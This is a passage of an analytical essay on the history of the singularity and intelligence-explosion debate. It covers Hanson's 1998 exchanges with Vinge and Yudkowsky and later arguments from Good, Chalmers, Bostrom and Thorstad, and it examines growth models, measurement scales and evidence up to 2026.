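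Hanson added in parentheses that the sentence would not establish Vinge's timing even if it were true. One would also have to know how steeply progress rises with processor speed. Suppose that world output doubles every 20 years and that processors become a thousand times faster. If the growth rate is proportional to speed, output will then double in about a week. If the growth rate rises only with the tenth root of speed, output will take 10 years to double. In both cases progress increases with processor speed, as the sentence says.

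### Finney's threshold

The programmer Hal Finney replied within a few hours, in *Re: Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998). He doubted that Vinge had such a simple relationship in mind. Finney thought computers would speed up progress by running simulations that were larger, faster and more realistic than any a mind could manage. Below some threshold of computing power, they would presumably make little difference, so they might have left growth unchanged so far because they had not yet reached it.

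Unless the location of a threshold is specified, any amount of disappointing data can be explained away by saying the threshold hasn't been reached. Finney suggested locating it by comparing the world's total computing power with humanity's total brainpower. If computing power kept growing at its existing rate, it would dominate the combined total within a few decades and could eventually be millions or billions of times greater. If computers had problem-solving methods as good as people's, they might then raise the world's ability to solve problems by a similar factor.

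Hanson replied that this was a plausible way to think about growth, though perhaps not Vinge's. If total computing power determined the pace of growth and kept increasing at its then-current rate, the result would be a doubling about every two years, or growth of 41% a year. That was roughly ten times as fast as the world economy had been growing and would be revolutionary by any historical standard, but Hanson still wasn't sure it was fast enough for Vinge. Hanson's estimate assumes that computing power will not start growing faster once computers do most of the world's thinking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another of the thirteen commentators, rejected that assumption.

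Finney also doubted that economic growth would measure much of the change. Laboratories might produce new ideas far faster than society could absorb them, and people who wanted to push ahead might separate from those who held back. Hanson answered that there had always been far more ideas than anyone could carry out, and that the speed of absorption had long been one of the limits on growth.

Hanson was right about economic history, but Finney's objection makes Hanson's original facts less persuasive. If progress means new ideas, a century of steady output growth alongside faster computers is weak evidence about it. But Finney offered no way to count ideas, so his version of the claim left progress without a measure. It was also more modest, because Vinge had predicted the end of the human era, not just a backlog in the laboratories.

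### A jump in output and a faster growth rate

Hanson had already raised another problem with inferring faster growth from faster minds in his written commentary. Making a calculation quicker, whether through a smarter mind or a faster clock, lowers the cost of some kinds of production once. World output jumps and then continues to grow at its old rate. The table compares a one-time gain of 50% with a lasting rise in the growth rate to 6%, for an economy that starts at size 1 and grows by 3% a year.

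| Year | No change | One-time gain of 50% | Growth rate raised to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 18.4 |

For the first fourteen years the one-time gain is worth more. An observer who looked only at the size of the economy in those early years could easily misjudge which change was revolutionary.

A faster mind could still raise the growth rate permanently if each improvement made the next one come sooner. Hanson described a popular version of this idea in which an engineer works on making itself 1% smarter, and then, being smarter, finishes the same task again in less time. If the first round takes a month, the total time in months is

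1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + 1/1.01³ + … = 101

so the engineer's intelligence reaches infinity after eight years and five months. This is hyperbolic growth again, and it depends on the task staying equally hard. If each round is 1% harder than the last, every round takes exactly a month and growth is merely exponential. If each is 2% harder, the rounds take longer and longer, and growth slows down.

Hanson expected the task to get harder because people usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and the benefit of each extra year eventually falls. Factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. Average IQ scores had risen for decades without accelerating. Software had made chip designers more productive without speeding up Moore's law, because the chips also became harder to design.

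These examples don't settle how a machine would do, because they all involve humans, who can't copy themselves or rewrite their own brains. But they do show that learning to think better need not produce acceleration, even when some of the improved thinking goes into better tools for thought. One could make the same objection about chips, test scores or scientific discoveries instead of world output, as long as the measure had equal units.

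Hanson granted that the growth rate might rise with the size of the economy, so that a one-time gain would also speed up later growth a little. But that process had been running for thousands of years, and on its own it was no reason to expect anything faster than the historical acceleration. He worked out his own model of that history two years later.

### Slow institutions and fashionable curves

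Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, objected to the assumptions that superintelligence would follow human-level AI quickly and almost automatically, and that it would change everything within hours, days or at most a few weeks.

More argued against a quick step from human-level AI to superintelligence. He pointed out that the world already contains many human-level intelligences, some of whom study cognition for a living, and that they had not yet made themselves much smarter. A machine that thought at human level, only faster, would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. He saw no reason why speed alone would bring it much closer to superintelligence without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence.

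Max More argued that change would not come overnight, because a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of which would keep working at their own pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before anyone could see much effect on productivity. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", and thought big improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

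The choice of measure affects More's two arguments differently. His point about institutions is strong if progress means world output, which can only grow as fast as people build factories and change how they work. It has little bearing on how quickly machines improve at mathematics, because mathematical results don't require factories. His doubts about getting from human-level AI to superintelligence concern the machines' abilities, so a steady trend in world output wouldn't confirm them.

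Vinge replied that in his experience More's view was unusual, because most people found human-level AI harder to believe in than the step beyond it. He referred back to the evolution analogy on the question of speed. He added that he hoped for a slow transition, which would be much safer.

Alexander Chislenko was suspicious of the practice of choosing a curve. He wrote that forecasters naturally pay most attention to whichever quantity is about to peak, because it is the most exciting trend of its day. They watched population while it followed a hyperbolic "law", then energy consumption once population growth slowed, then expansion into space, and finally computer memory and speed. Each time, all earlier history seemed to lead up to the current explosion. Chislenko recalled calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

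This charge of selection bias applies to any measure. When people pick a variable because it has been growing fast, its past growth is poor evidence that it will keep growing fast, since they would have ignored it otherwise. Vinge agreed that people do this, but answered that hardware was a special case because powerful computers are plausibly connected to the creation of superhuman intelligence, whether or not they are in fashion. Offering a mechanism is a proper reply to a charge of selection bias, but this mechanism supports only the claim that superhuman intelligence will arrive, not claims about the speed of progress afterwards. Chislenko also doubted that more hardware would be enough to create superhuman intelligence, arguing that if engineers could model a small insect today, a million times more memory and speed would only let them model many insects very quickly.

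### Murphy's Counterpoint

In his responses, Vinge reduced his thesis to two claims. The first was that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years. The second was that it would lead to forms of progress qualitatively less understandable than those of the past. Neither claim includes a growth rate or any other quantity. Vinge still expected Bostrom's Verticality as a plausible side effect, but no longer counted it as part of the thesis.

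Vinge was more specific about how he might be wrong. He imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why it had been obvious all along that no superhuman machine would appear. He thought the most likely explanation was what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that the maximum effectiveness of a software system grows only in proportion to the logarithm of its hardware's effectiveness (speed, memory and bandwidth). Each doubling of hardware effectiveness would therefore add at most the same fixed amount to software effectiveness, so under Moore's law software would improve linearly while hardware improved exponentially. In this scenario, large software projects would keep failing because they were too complex.

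Vinge admitted at once that the Counterpoint was "a bungle" as stated, because he had not defined the effectiveness of software quantitatively. Without an agreed unit, the same programs could score 1, 2, 3 and 4 after successive doublings of hardware, or 2, 4, 8 and 16. The Counterpoint is true on the first scale but false on the second, where software keeps pace with hardware.

Vinge offered symptoms to watch for rather than a measure. In 1993 he listed the automation of higher and higher-level jobs, leading to real technological unemployment, and the ever faster spread of ideas. He wrote that new ideas had once taken decades to catch on and now seemed to take eighteen months, though he conceded that he might just be losing his imagination with age. In 1998 he added that leading research organisations would no longer suffer crippling shortages of scientists and engineers.

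Vinge's most distinctive symptom concerned how people build software. If programmers continued to specify every step, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to non-deterministic methods borrowed from biology, the singularity was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in the terms we use for animals. An observer could check this prediction by a stated time, but it concerns methods, which can spread without speeding up progress.

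### Hanson gives up

The focused discussion lasted ten days. On 16 September, Hanson conceded, writing "O.K. Uncle". He had assumed that Vinge had a concept specific enough to hold people's attention, but now concluded that Vinge meant little more than that big changes would come with superhuman minds. Vinge also had dramatic opinions about when this would happen and how fast things would move afterward, but according to Hanson, these were not part of the concept, and Vinge was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them.

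That was a little harsh, since Vinge had offered the evolution analogy as a defence and had openly described his approach as comparing scenarios. But his scenarios varied widely. The day before Hanson's concession, Vinge had ranked a very fast takeoff first, followed by no singularity at all because programmers never learn to manage complexity. In his later additions to the essay, a hard takeoff takes a few hundred hours and a soft one takes decades, perhaps more than a century, which makes the longest takeoff thousands of times as long as the shortest. Hanson needed a single growth curve to test, but someone who takes that whole range seriously isn't committed to one.

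Another participant, Greg Burch, doubted that analysis as rigorous as Hanson wanted was possible until someone could quantify intelligence. In the post that Hanson quotes, Burch said that the concept was poorly understood and was implicit in other key terms, such as "human equivalence". He thought the discussion would still have a point but would be less precise than people might like.

Hanson disagreed in a post of 21 September, the day after the debate was due to end. He thought there were many reasonable ways to make the concept of intelligence more precise, and that economists knew a lot about how intelligence helps technology and the economy grow. He suggested that people with intuitions about a singularity might not have tried to express them in those terms.

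Hanson was right about claims concerning world output, since a forecast that the economy will double every month can be proved wrong without defining intelligence. Burch's objection applies to the mechanism. The claim that a mind 1% smarter will improve itself 1% faster requires a scale on which 1% of intelligence means something, and IQ scores do little more than rank people. Hanson's observation that IQ scores had risen steadily instead of accelerating depends on such a scale too. But Burch's objection did not support Vinge either, because deriving a forecast of runaway growth requires measuring intelligence at least as well as testing one does.

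### Inside the window

By December 2026, about 22 years of Vinge's window had passed and four remained. The sentence about processor speed that Hanson drew from Vinge's essay has held up poorly. The clock speed of ordinary processors levelled off in the mid-2000s at a few billion cycles per second, and much of the major progress in AI came later. Computing power kept growing because engineers used more processors at once. Finney's choice of total computing power was therefore the better measure, and he had warned that Vinge probably didn't mean anything as simple as clock speed.

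The symptom of biological methods appeared at about the time expected. In 2012, fourteen years after Vinge wrote about it, a neural network won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Engineers train such networks on examples instead of writing out their rules, and now often study them by experiment, much as biologists study animals. By late 2026, AI systems built this way were writing software and proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This is strong evidence for Vinge's claim that superhuman intelligence was a plausible prospect, and against the insects in Chislenko's example.

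Murphy's Counterpoint has not been shown to be wrong, because the effectiveness of software still has no agreed unit. If AI systems are judged by exam marks, each tenfold increase in computing may add a similar number of marks, much as the Counterpoint says. METR instead measures the length of the tasks they can finish, and finds exponential growth.

Whether the event itself has happened also depends partly on how it is defined. AI systems surpass the best people at some intellectual tasks and fail at others that most people find easy, and Vinge never said how much of human ability a machine had to exceed. The other symptoms he predicted have appeared only in part, since automation has reached highly skilled work but lasting mass unemployment has not followed.

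World output, the measure Hanson tried first, was still growing by about 3% a year, much as it did in the 1990s, so nothing like Verticality had appeared in it. Rapidly improving machines in a slowly changing economy are roughly what More expected, but his argument about institutions assumed a world that already had superintelligence, so it has not yet been tested.

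## Yudkowsky's self-improving AI and the demand for empirical support

Vinge never gave Hanson a growth rate, but Eliezer Yudkowsky had published one two years before the debate. In *Sites*, a post to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web essay called "Staring into the Singularity". He was seventeen and self-taught, and he later co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The essay extends Moore's law past the point where computers take over the research that sustains it.

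### Computers that design faster computers

Yudkowsky had tried the argument out on Hanson two days earlier. Hanson had objected that smarter beings might take longer to get smarter still if the task became harder quickly enough. Yudkowsky replied that speed alone would do. Computing power doubles every two years because researchers spend two years on each doubling. If the researchers are computers, each doubling takes two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. Once their hardware runs twice as fast, they get through two subjective years in one calendar year. So the first doubling after computers match human researchers takes 2 years, the next takes 1, and the one after that takes 6 months:

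2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

After four years computing power is infinite.

The same argument works as a growth rule. Let C be the speed of the computers, with C = 1 when they match human researchers. Speed grows by a constant percentage per unit of subjective time, τ, so dC/dτ = a·C. Subjective time runs C times as fast as calendar time, so dτ/dt = C. Multiplying the two gives

dC/dt = a·C²

This is the hyperbolic rule with b = 1. One factor of C comes from ordinary Moore's law, and the other from the researchers speeding up. With a two-year doubling time, a is 0.347 per year and C reaches infinity after 1/a, or 2.9 years. The stepwise version takes 4 years because its researchers must finish a whole generation of machines before they run faster.

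Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of induction, had described a similar four-year explosion in 1985. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) discusses his model and proves that any such process can reach infinity in finite time only if the lengths of the generations add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. Tiny gains are enough if the generations shrink fast enough, but if every generation takes at least some fixed time, such as a month, the process can't get there however large the gains are. Yudkowsky's argument therefore works only if every step between one chip and the next, including building the factory, speeds up with the processors.

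Hanson replied in two lines that computer power was not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky would need a more detailed argument that it doubles every two subjective years.

Later that month, in an email titled *Nanotechnology* (1996), Yudkowsky dated the explosion to roughly 2025. He put the human brain at 10¹⁷ operations per second and the computers of the day at 10¹², doubling every eighteen months. Closing that gap would take about 17 doublings, or 25 years, and he added three years for the explosion itself. The largest supercomputers passed 10¹⁷ operations per second in about 2018, ahead of his schedule, but the explosion had not happened three years later. His hardware trend held up, but Hanson was right that matching the brain's raw computing power would not by itself produce a researcher. In the same email, Yudkowsky called the argument "totally implausible" as it stands. He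 thought it too optimistic because a dish of bacteria doesn't outweigh the world in four days, and too pessimistic because bacteria can't think.

### Hanson's two readings

By 1998 the essay gave about 2035 as the expected date for human-equivalent computers. On 18 September, two days after giving up on Vinge, Hanson quoted the passage at length and called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. He could not tell whose computing was supposed to set the speed of hardware progress, so he tried two possibilities.

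If the model measured all the thinking done by humanity and its computers, history was against it. The human population grew enormously over thousands of years while computing hardware did not improve at all. The population had also tripled since 1930, and Hanson writes that hardware doubling times "have tracked this increase". He presumably left out a "not", since the sentence as written would support the model. He also asked why the model excluded animal brains.

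If hardware progress depended only on the thinking that went into research, Moore's law should have sped up as the industry hired more researchers. Hanson believed it had not, but he asked whether anyone had figures. Economists later supplied them. He doubted that a crowd of people working on computers in 1700 would have achieved much, or that doubling the number of researchers next year would double the rate of improvement.

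Headcount is an imperfect test because two people working together get in each other's way, while one person working at double speed does not. But if Moore's law needed more and more researchers because chips kept getting harder to design, fast researchers would face the same difficulty. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many subjective years as the last, the explosion takes 8 years instead of 4. If each takes twice as many, the researchers' extra speed only offsets the extra work, and growth stays exponential.

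Damien Sullivan, another participant, disputed the premise that "constant, unenhanced minds" had produced Moore's law. Sullivan wrote that engineers already used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and probably could not have built current chips otherwise. The feedback loop that was supposed to cause an explosion had been running for years, and growth was still exponential.

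The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out what such a partial loop should look like. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumes that each unit of knowledge, W, multiplies computer speed, V, by the same factor, so V = e^W. When humans do all the research, knowledge grows steadily and speed follows Moore's law. When computers do it all, knowledge grows in proportion to V, and the result is dV/dt = V², Yudkowsky's equation. When both contribute,

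dV/dt = V·(1 + V)

As long as V is small, this is almost indistinguishable from ordinary exponential growth, and then it shoots up. Sullivan's observation therefore fits both equally well. To tell them apart in advance, someone would have to measure how much of the research the computers were doing.

Moravec also thought V = e^W was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. He tried weaker relationships and found that growth is exponential if speed is proportional to knowledge, but that the equations still reach infinity in finite time if speed rises with the square of knowledge. The same happens with any power of W above 1. An explosion therefore doesn't require an extravagant assumption, but whether it happens depends on an exponent that neither Moravec nor anyone else in the debate had measured.

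### A least case without a lower bound

Yudkowsky replied within hours that the passage was meant to illustrate positive feedback, not to be a technical argument. He found the scenario implausible because nothing guaranteed that the doublings would continue or that AIs would have the same abilities as human researchers. He defended it as a "least-case argument" because it ignored nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought, all of which he expected to speed things up. He argued that once technology can improve intelligence, we can no longer judge the speed of progress from the human record.

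Hanson rejected this because a least case has to be a lower bound, and he and Sullivan had given reasons to think the scenario was too fast. Omitting factors that would speed up progress doesn't make an estimate conservative if it also omits factors that would slow progress down.

When Hanson asked for something more technical, Yudkowsky declined to write equations of the kind economists use, which he said had never successfully predicted the course of the human race. He said he could draw a graph from past trends in computing and the record of economic revolutions, but it would be "a statistical lie". Refusing to fit a curve to data that cannot support it has some merit, but he still gave a very precise timetable. He thought that, given the computing power of a human brain and a Manhattan Project, he could build an AI with superhuman technological abilities within five years, and that the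 singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

Yudkowsky soon distanced himself further from the idea that the function goes to infinity. In a 2000 letter to a programming magazine, he wrote that he and others had "half-seriously speculated" that it does, and complained that people now confused the singularity with any graph that goes to infinity, including the one for world population. He later declared everything he had written up to 2002 obsolete.

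### Seed AI and the Transcend Point

Yudkowsky's more serious argument in 1998 concerned software. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) uses three quantities to describe the progress of a *seed AI*, an AI designed to improve its own program. *Power* is the raw computing available to the AI, *efficiency* is how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of power, and *intelligence* is the result. In the short term, power is fixed or has a ceiling such as the whole internet, so the AI can only grow through a loop between efficiency and intelligence. A more intelligent AI is better at optimizing its own code, which makes it more efficient and therefore more intelligent.

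A loop like this can die out. Suppose that gaining one point of intelligence allows the AI to find improvements worth another k points, that those lead to k² more, and so on. If k is 0.5, the gains add up to 2 points. If it is 0.9, they add up to 10. If it is 1 or more, they grow without limit. Yudkowsky calls it a bottleneck when the loop dies out. He calls the point where it becomes self-sustaining the *Transcend Point*. At that point, each gain in intelligence makes the AI efficient enough to gain at least as much again, or at least enough to keep the process going. He places a Singularity Point beyond this, where the AI can also increase its own power by designing better hardware.

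Yudkowsky guessed that the main bottleneck would be architecture. An AI would need to understand its own overall design to give itself new abilities, and until then it could only tune the parts it already had. His precedent was EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb but could not program itself to work in new domains. He expected AI to stay at this bottleneck for a long time, then improve sharply, starting below human intelligence and rapidly passing it.

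He was also arguing with Max More, who doubted that human-level AI would lead quickly to anything much greater. Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised, and conceded that humans might all have similar intelligence because they are stuck at a universal bottleneck. But he answered that genes, not human intelligence, wire human brains, through a process of brain development much less clever than a human programmer, so the bottleneck may belong to that process. He added that a human-level AI would combine human understanding with a computer's speed, like the chess champion Garry Kasparov with IBM's Deep Blue inside his head. Still, he thought the wrong combination of power and efficiency could hold an AI at the human level for up to ten years.

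The Transcend Point is a real growth hypothesis, because it identifies a mechanism and states a condition under which that mechanism would produce runaway growth. But testing whether one increment of intelligence equals another requires an interval scale. On an ordinal scale, which only ranks, relabelling an AI's scores could move it from one side of the Transcend Point to the other. Yudkowsky's looser wording about sustaining the reaction avoids this problem, but it means little more than that the process will continue as long as it continues. The condition is also stated in rounds of improvement rather than months, so it doesn't give a date.

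### Hanson asks for the source

Yudkowsky posted extracts to the list on 7 September as *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), including his claim that nobody can infer the path of a seed AI from human brains. The next day Hanson asked where Yudkowsky's conclusions came from, "if not by analogy with other intelligence growth processes". Hanson said people had been getting more intelligent for a hundred thousand years, at least in a six-year-old's sense of knowing more and being able to do more, and he drew three lessons from that history.

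- Smarter creatures are better at making any given improvement, but they make the easy, valuable ones first, and the two effects counteract each other.
- Growth is social. The whole world economy improves together, rather than one creature improving itself.
- Large, easy improvements are very rare, and most growth comes from the accumulation of small ones.

He then asked why an isolated seed AI should find a very long stream of large, easy improvements when nothing similar ever had.

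Yudkowsky answered, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". He argued that nature offers no analogies because it contains no minds that redesign themselves. Evolution is separate from the humans it optimizes, whereas a seed AI optimizes itself, so he thought its progress would follow a different kind of path. He expected that progress to be very easy or very hard, with little in between, because each gain either supports the next or doesn't. He thought the record showed the same pattern even without feedback. In his view, the Cro-Magnons had appeared suddenly, and AI research consisted of a few big wins, such as neural networks and EURISKO, in "a vast wasteland of useless failures".

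Two days later, Hanson pointed out that this argument consisted of an analogy and Yudkowsky's impression of AI research. He argued that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress, they would fit on a page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Lenat himself had concluded from EURISKO that researchers had already found most of the big wins, and he had gone on to collect thousands of small pieces of knowledge. Hanson also denied that self-improvement was new, since people can change their own culture by choosing to teach their children different things. The arrival of the Cro-Magnons may have raised the growth rate, but their numbers did not increase a hundredfold in a few years. In Hanson's view, history gave some support to faster growth in the future, but not to "AI gods in a few weeks".

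Hanson had the stronger case on the evidence. "C optimized by C" shows that there is a feedback loop, but not how strong it is, and every argument Yudkowsky gave for a strong one came from the history he had ruled out. His claim that feedback is inherently unbalanced is harder to dismiss, because a loop has to be finely tuned to stay at exactly k = 1. But k can change over time, and if improvements get harder as the AI gets better, k drifts downwards and growth slows gradually. The world economy also feeds its output back into its own growth, and it has grown at a fairly steady percentage for decades.

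Yudkowsky's view of big wins looks better in hindsight. Neural networks, which he listed among them, have mattered far more than the knowledge Lenat later collected by hand. But progress with neural networks has also required enormous amounts of data and computing and many small engineering improvements, and tens of thousands of people have contributed to it, much as Hanson's lessons would suggest.

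On 17 September Hanson tried again, listing possible analogies, from the growth of cities to the record of computer learning programs, and asking which Yudkowsky would accept. If he accepted none, Hanson asked him to state his theory concisely, say where he got it, and say what could count as empirical support for it.

Yudkowsky's hypothesis was that superhuman intelligence would move very quickly from about five times human intelligence to nanotechnology and "billions of times human intelligence". He said the reasons for believing this could be understood only with technical knowledge, and that his theory was advanced enough to disprove other people's scenarios but not to prove his own. He rejected Hanson's measure, saying he neither knew nor cared about rapid growth in the world economy.

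The sentence is concise, but it uses multiples of intelligence, which require a ratio scale. Elsewhere in the post, Yudkowsky writes of a billion times a human's *raw power*, which makes sense because computing power is measured in operations per second. But his own account of seed AI says that intelligence also depends on efficiency, so a billion times the power need not give a billion times the intelligence. Hanson's last question, about empirical support, got no answer beyond the appeal to expertise.

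### "Better at what?"

If each AI designs a better one, Hal Finney asked, "better at what?" He argued that getting better only at designing the next AI would be meaningless, and that selecting for that skill alone might produce idiot savants. IQ tests might serve at first, but the AIs would outgrow them and have to write their own, and it is hard to judge an intelligence greater than one's own. Finney also thought intelligence might turn out to be a search through possible solutions. Search problems grow exponentially, so a tenfold increase in computing power might bring only a modest improvement.

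Yudkowsky had noticed the circularity, writing elsewhere that measuring efficiency at self-enhancement "leads to circular logic". He proposed that a seed AI would redesign itself one module at a time, and that each module could be judged by simple criteria, such as speed, search depth, or whether a new chess module can beat Deep Blue. The ability of the whole AI would then be measured by how well it redesigns modules. For the exponential searches, he pointed to quantum computers, but they only reduce the number of steps in an unstructured search to its square root, which is still exponential.

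The answer about modules works for engineering. Developers can measure whether a program runs twice as fast without defining intelligence, and AI developers today improve their systems by testing them on many separate tasks. The answer is less useful for a growth hypothesis, because showing that the whole AI is accelerating requires combining speed, search depth and chess ability into one number, and the choice of weights will influence the shape of the curve. Ability at redesigning modules would be a better measure of progress, because it is the ability that feeds back into further improvement, but Yudkowsky proposed no units for it.

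### From engineers' computers to returns on reinvestment

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the exchange as a book. Hanson still expected any acceleration to spread through the whole economy, while Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project might outgrow everyone else. They also still disagreed about method. Hanson wanted to rely on concepts that had already explained past growth well. In the post "Underconstrained Abstractions", Yudkowsky replied that several concepts often fit the past but lead to very different predictions about new conditions.

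Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* returned to Moore's law with a thought experiment in which engineers at the chip maker Intel had to work with computers from 1998, or could use sealed computers from 2018. He thought that anyone who expected Moore's law to slow down or speed up in proportion would be far off. He now accepted Sullivan's point that computers already help to design computers, but argued that this loop is weak because a faster computer doesn't make an engineer think faster. The loop becomes strong when the engineers themselves run on the chips.

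This account explains why decades of feedback had produced no explosion, and makes it clearer than the 1998 posts did when that should change. It also means those decades provided almost no evidence for the strong loop, so the case for that loop still rested on the model.

In 2013 Yudkowsky changed his approach to evidence. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which he summarizes in *New report*, identifies "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as the key issue. An AI, or a civilization, can invest its thinking in faster computers or better algorithms, which make more thinking possible. If each round of investment returns enough to fund a larger next round, growth runs away. If the returns diminish too quickly, growth fades. This restates the Transcend Point in economic terms. In 1998 Yudkowsky had rejected every analogy Hanson listed, but the 2013 report treats human evolution, Moore's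 law and the history of computer chess as relevant evidence. It also proposes that each side write down its return curves, so that those inconsistent with history can be ruled out.

Human evolution is the main evidence he offers for high returns. Brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years, and the last part of that growth seems to have brought large new abilities without requiring far more natural selection than the earlier part. If intelligence became drastically harder to improve near the human level, evolution should have slowed there. But by his own 1998 argument, evolution is a different optimizer from a self-improving AI, and the evidence covers only a short stretch of the intelligence scale. The report sets out what would have to be measured and leaves most of the measurements open, which is close to what Hanson had asked for fifteen years earlier.

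### Good, Chalmers and Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good had made the basic argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Good's argument requires only an ordinal scale, because each machine just has to be better than the last. So it doesn't establish an explosion. Machines that scored 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on would improve forever without reaching 2.

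In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers tried to close this gap with his proportionality thesis, which says that skill at designing intelligent systems always rises in proportion to the designer's intelligence. If every machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, intelligence rises a thousandfold in 73 generations. That takes six years if a generation lasts a month and 73 years if it lasts a year, so the thesis also needs a generation time. In a reply to critics, *The Singularity* (2012), Chalmers defined an intelligence explosion as a "rapid" rise to superintelligence through successive generations, but he did not specify how rapid. His evidence for proportionality was that a fairly small difference between Alan Turing and an average person meant that Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance.

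In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom modeled the rate of change in intelligence as optimization power, the design effort applied, divided by *recalcitrance*, the effort needed for each unit of improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence, I, growth is exponential when recalcitrance stays constant and hyperbolic when it falls as 1/I. In Bostrom's example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Those numbers follow from dI/dt = a·I·(1 + I), with outside designers contributing as much as the AI does at the start. Moravec wrote the same equation in 1999 for people and computers working together. Bostrom supported falling recalcitrance by supposing that a roughly constant design effort had doubled the system's capacity every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law and improvements in software.

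### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether any of this supports the growth hypothesis. His *Against the singularity hypothesis*, published online in 2024, accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that AI may approach the human level. It disputes the stronger claim that self-improving AI will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He notes that world population also grew hyperbolically, but only for a while, so advocates have to show both that AI's accelerating growth would start and that it would last.

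Chalmers's example of Turing can't show this because it comes from a single moment at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Thorstad adds that the example confuses intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but did not design computers.

Thorstad bases his objection about measurement on transistor counts. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. Anyone who accepts that figure has to say what kind of intelligence grew that much, and why it should bring a proportional ability to design AI. Thorstad thinks the useful kinds grow much more slowly. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing had brought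 only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, makes the same point against Good with a chart of computer chess ratings, which rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years.

But the straight line depends on the rating scale. Under the Elo system used in chess, a player 100 points ahead of an opponent should score 64%, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. So when a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply metrics that grow exponentially, and the odds calculated from the same chess games are one. METR's time horizons are another. Neither measures the ability to design better AI, so they aren't enough to support the singularity hypothesis, but linear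 Elo ratings are only weak evidence against it.

Thorstad's other objections concern the growth itself. Discoveries become harder to make because the easy ones are made first. Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work becomes instantaneous and the rest does not change, the whole algorithm runs only ten times faster. Physical limits, such as the heat that a chip can withstand, rule out some other ways to sustain growth. Thorstad does not claim that these objections make an explosion impossible, but he thinks they put the burden of proof on those who predict one.

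Thorstad objects to Bostrom that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant, since sustaining it took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. But hardware capacity doubled some 21 times over those years, a two-millionfold increase, so the effort needed for each unit of capacity still fell, though less steeply than Bostrom assumed. Thorstad's conclusion that recalcitrance rose therefore depends on his claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. Diminishing returns of this size would also barely delay the explosion in Yudkowsky's recursive Moore's law, if the rest of the model were right. An eighteenfold rise over 21 doublings means that each doubling took about 15% more effort than the one before. In Yudkowsky's series, where each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast, this raises the sum from 4 years to about 4.7. The bottleneck objection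 is more serious for that model, because factories, experiments and deliveries of materials don't speed up just because the designers do.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) formalizes this comparison. It defines a software intelligence explosion as a case where the growth rate of AI technology keeps rising, by a sustained proportion, as the technology improves. In its model, an explosion occurs only if the research effort gained from better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Evidence of diminishing returns, like Thorstad's, therefore establishes only that ideas are getting harder to find, not whether the added research effort is enough to compensate.

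*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a direct reply to the philosophers' criticism, accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but maintains that self-improvement could still change the abilities of AI systems quickly enough to matter for safety. This concedes much of Thorstad's argument, which targeted sustained growth over many orders of magnitude. But it limits what follows from that argument, because an AI that improves tenfold in a year and then stops would refute the singularity hypothesis as he defines it and still leave people very little time to prepare.

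Evidence for this weaker claim is easier to collect because it covers a few generations of AI systems instead of an unlimited series. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for self-improving AI, warns that even demonstrated gains in a system's ability to improve itself over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration, and that a larger gain in one generation need not make the next one arrive sooner. It asks researchers to measure each generation's gain and the time and resources it took, and to check whether progress in AI research carries over to other abilities.

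## Kurzweil's accelerating returns and the choice of data points

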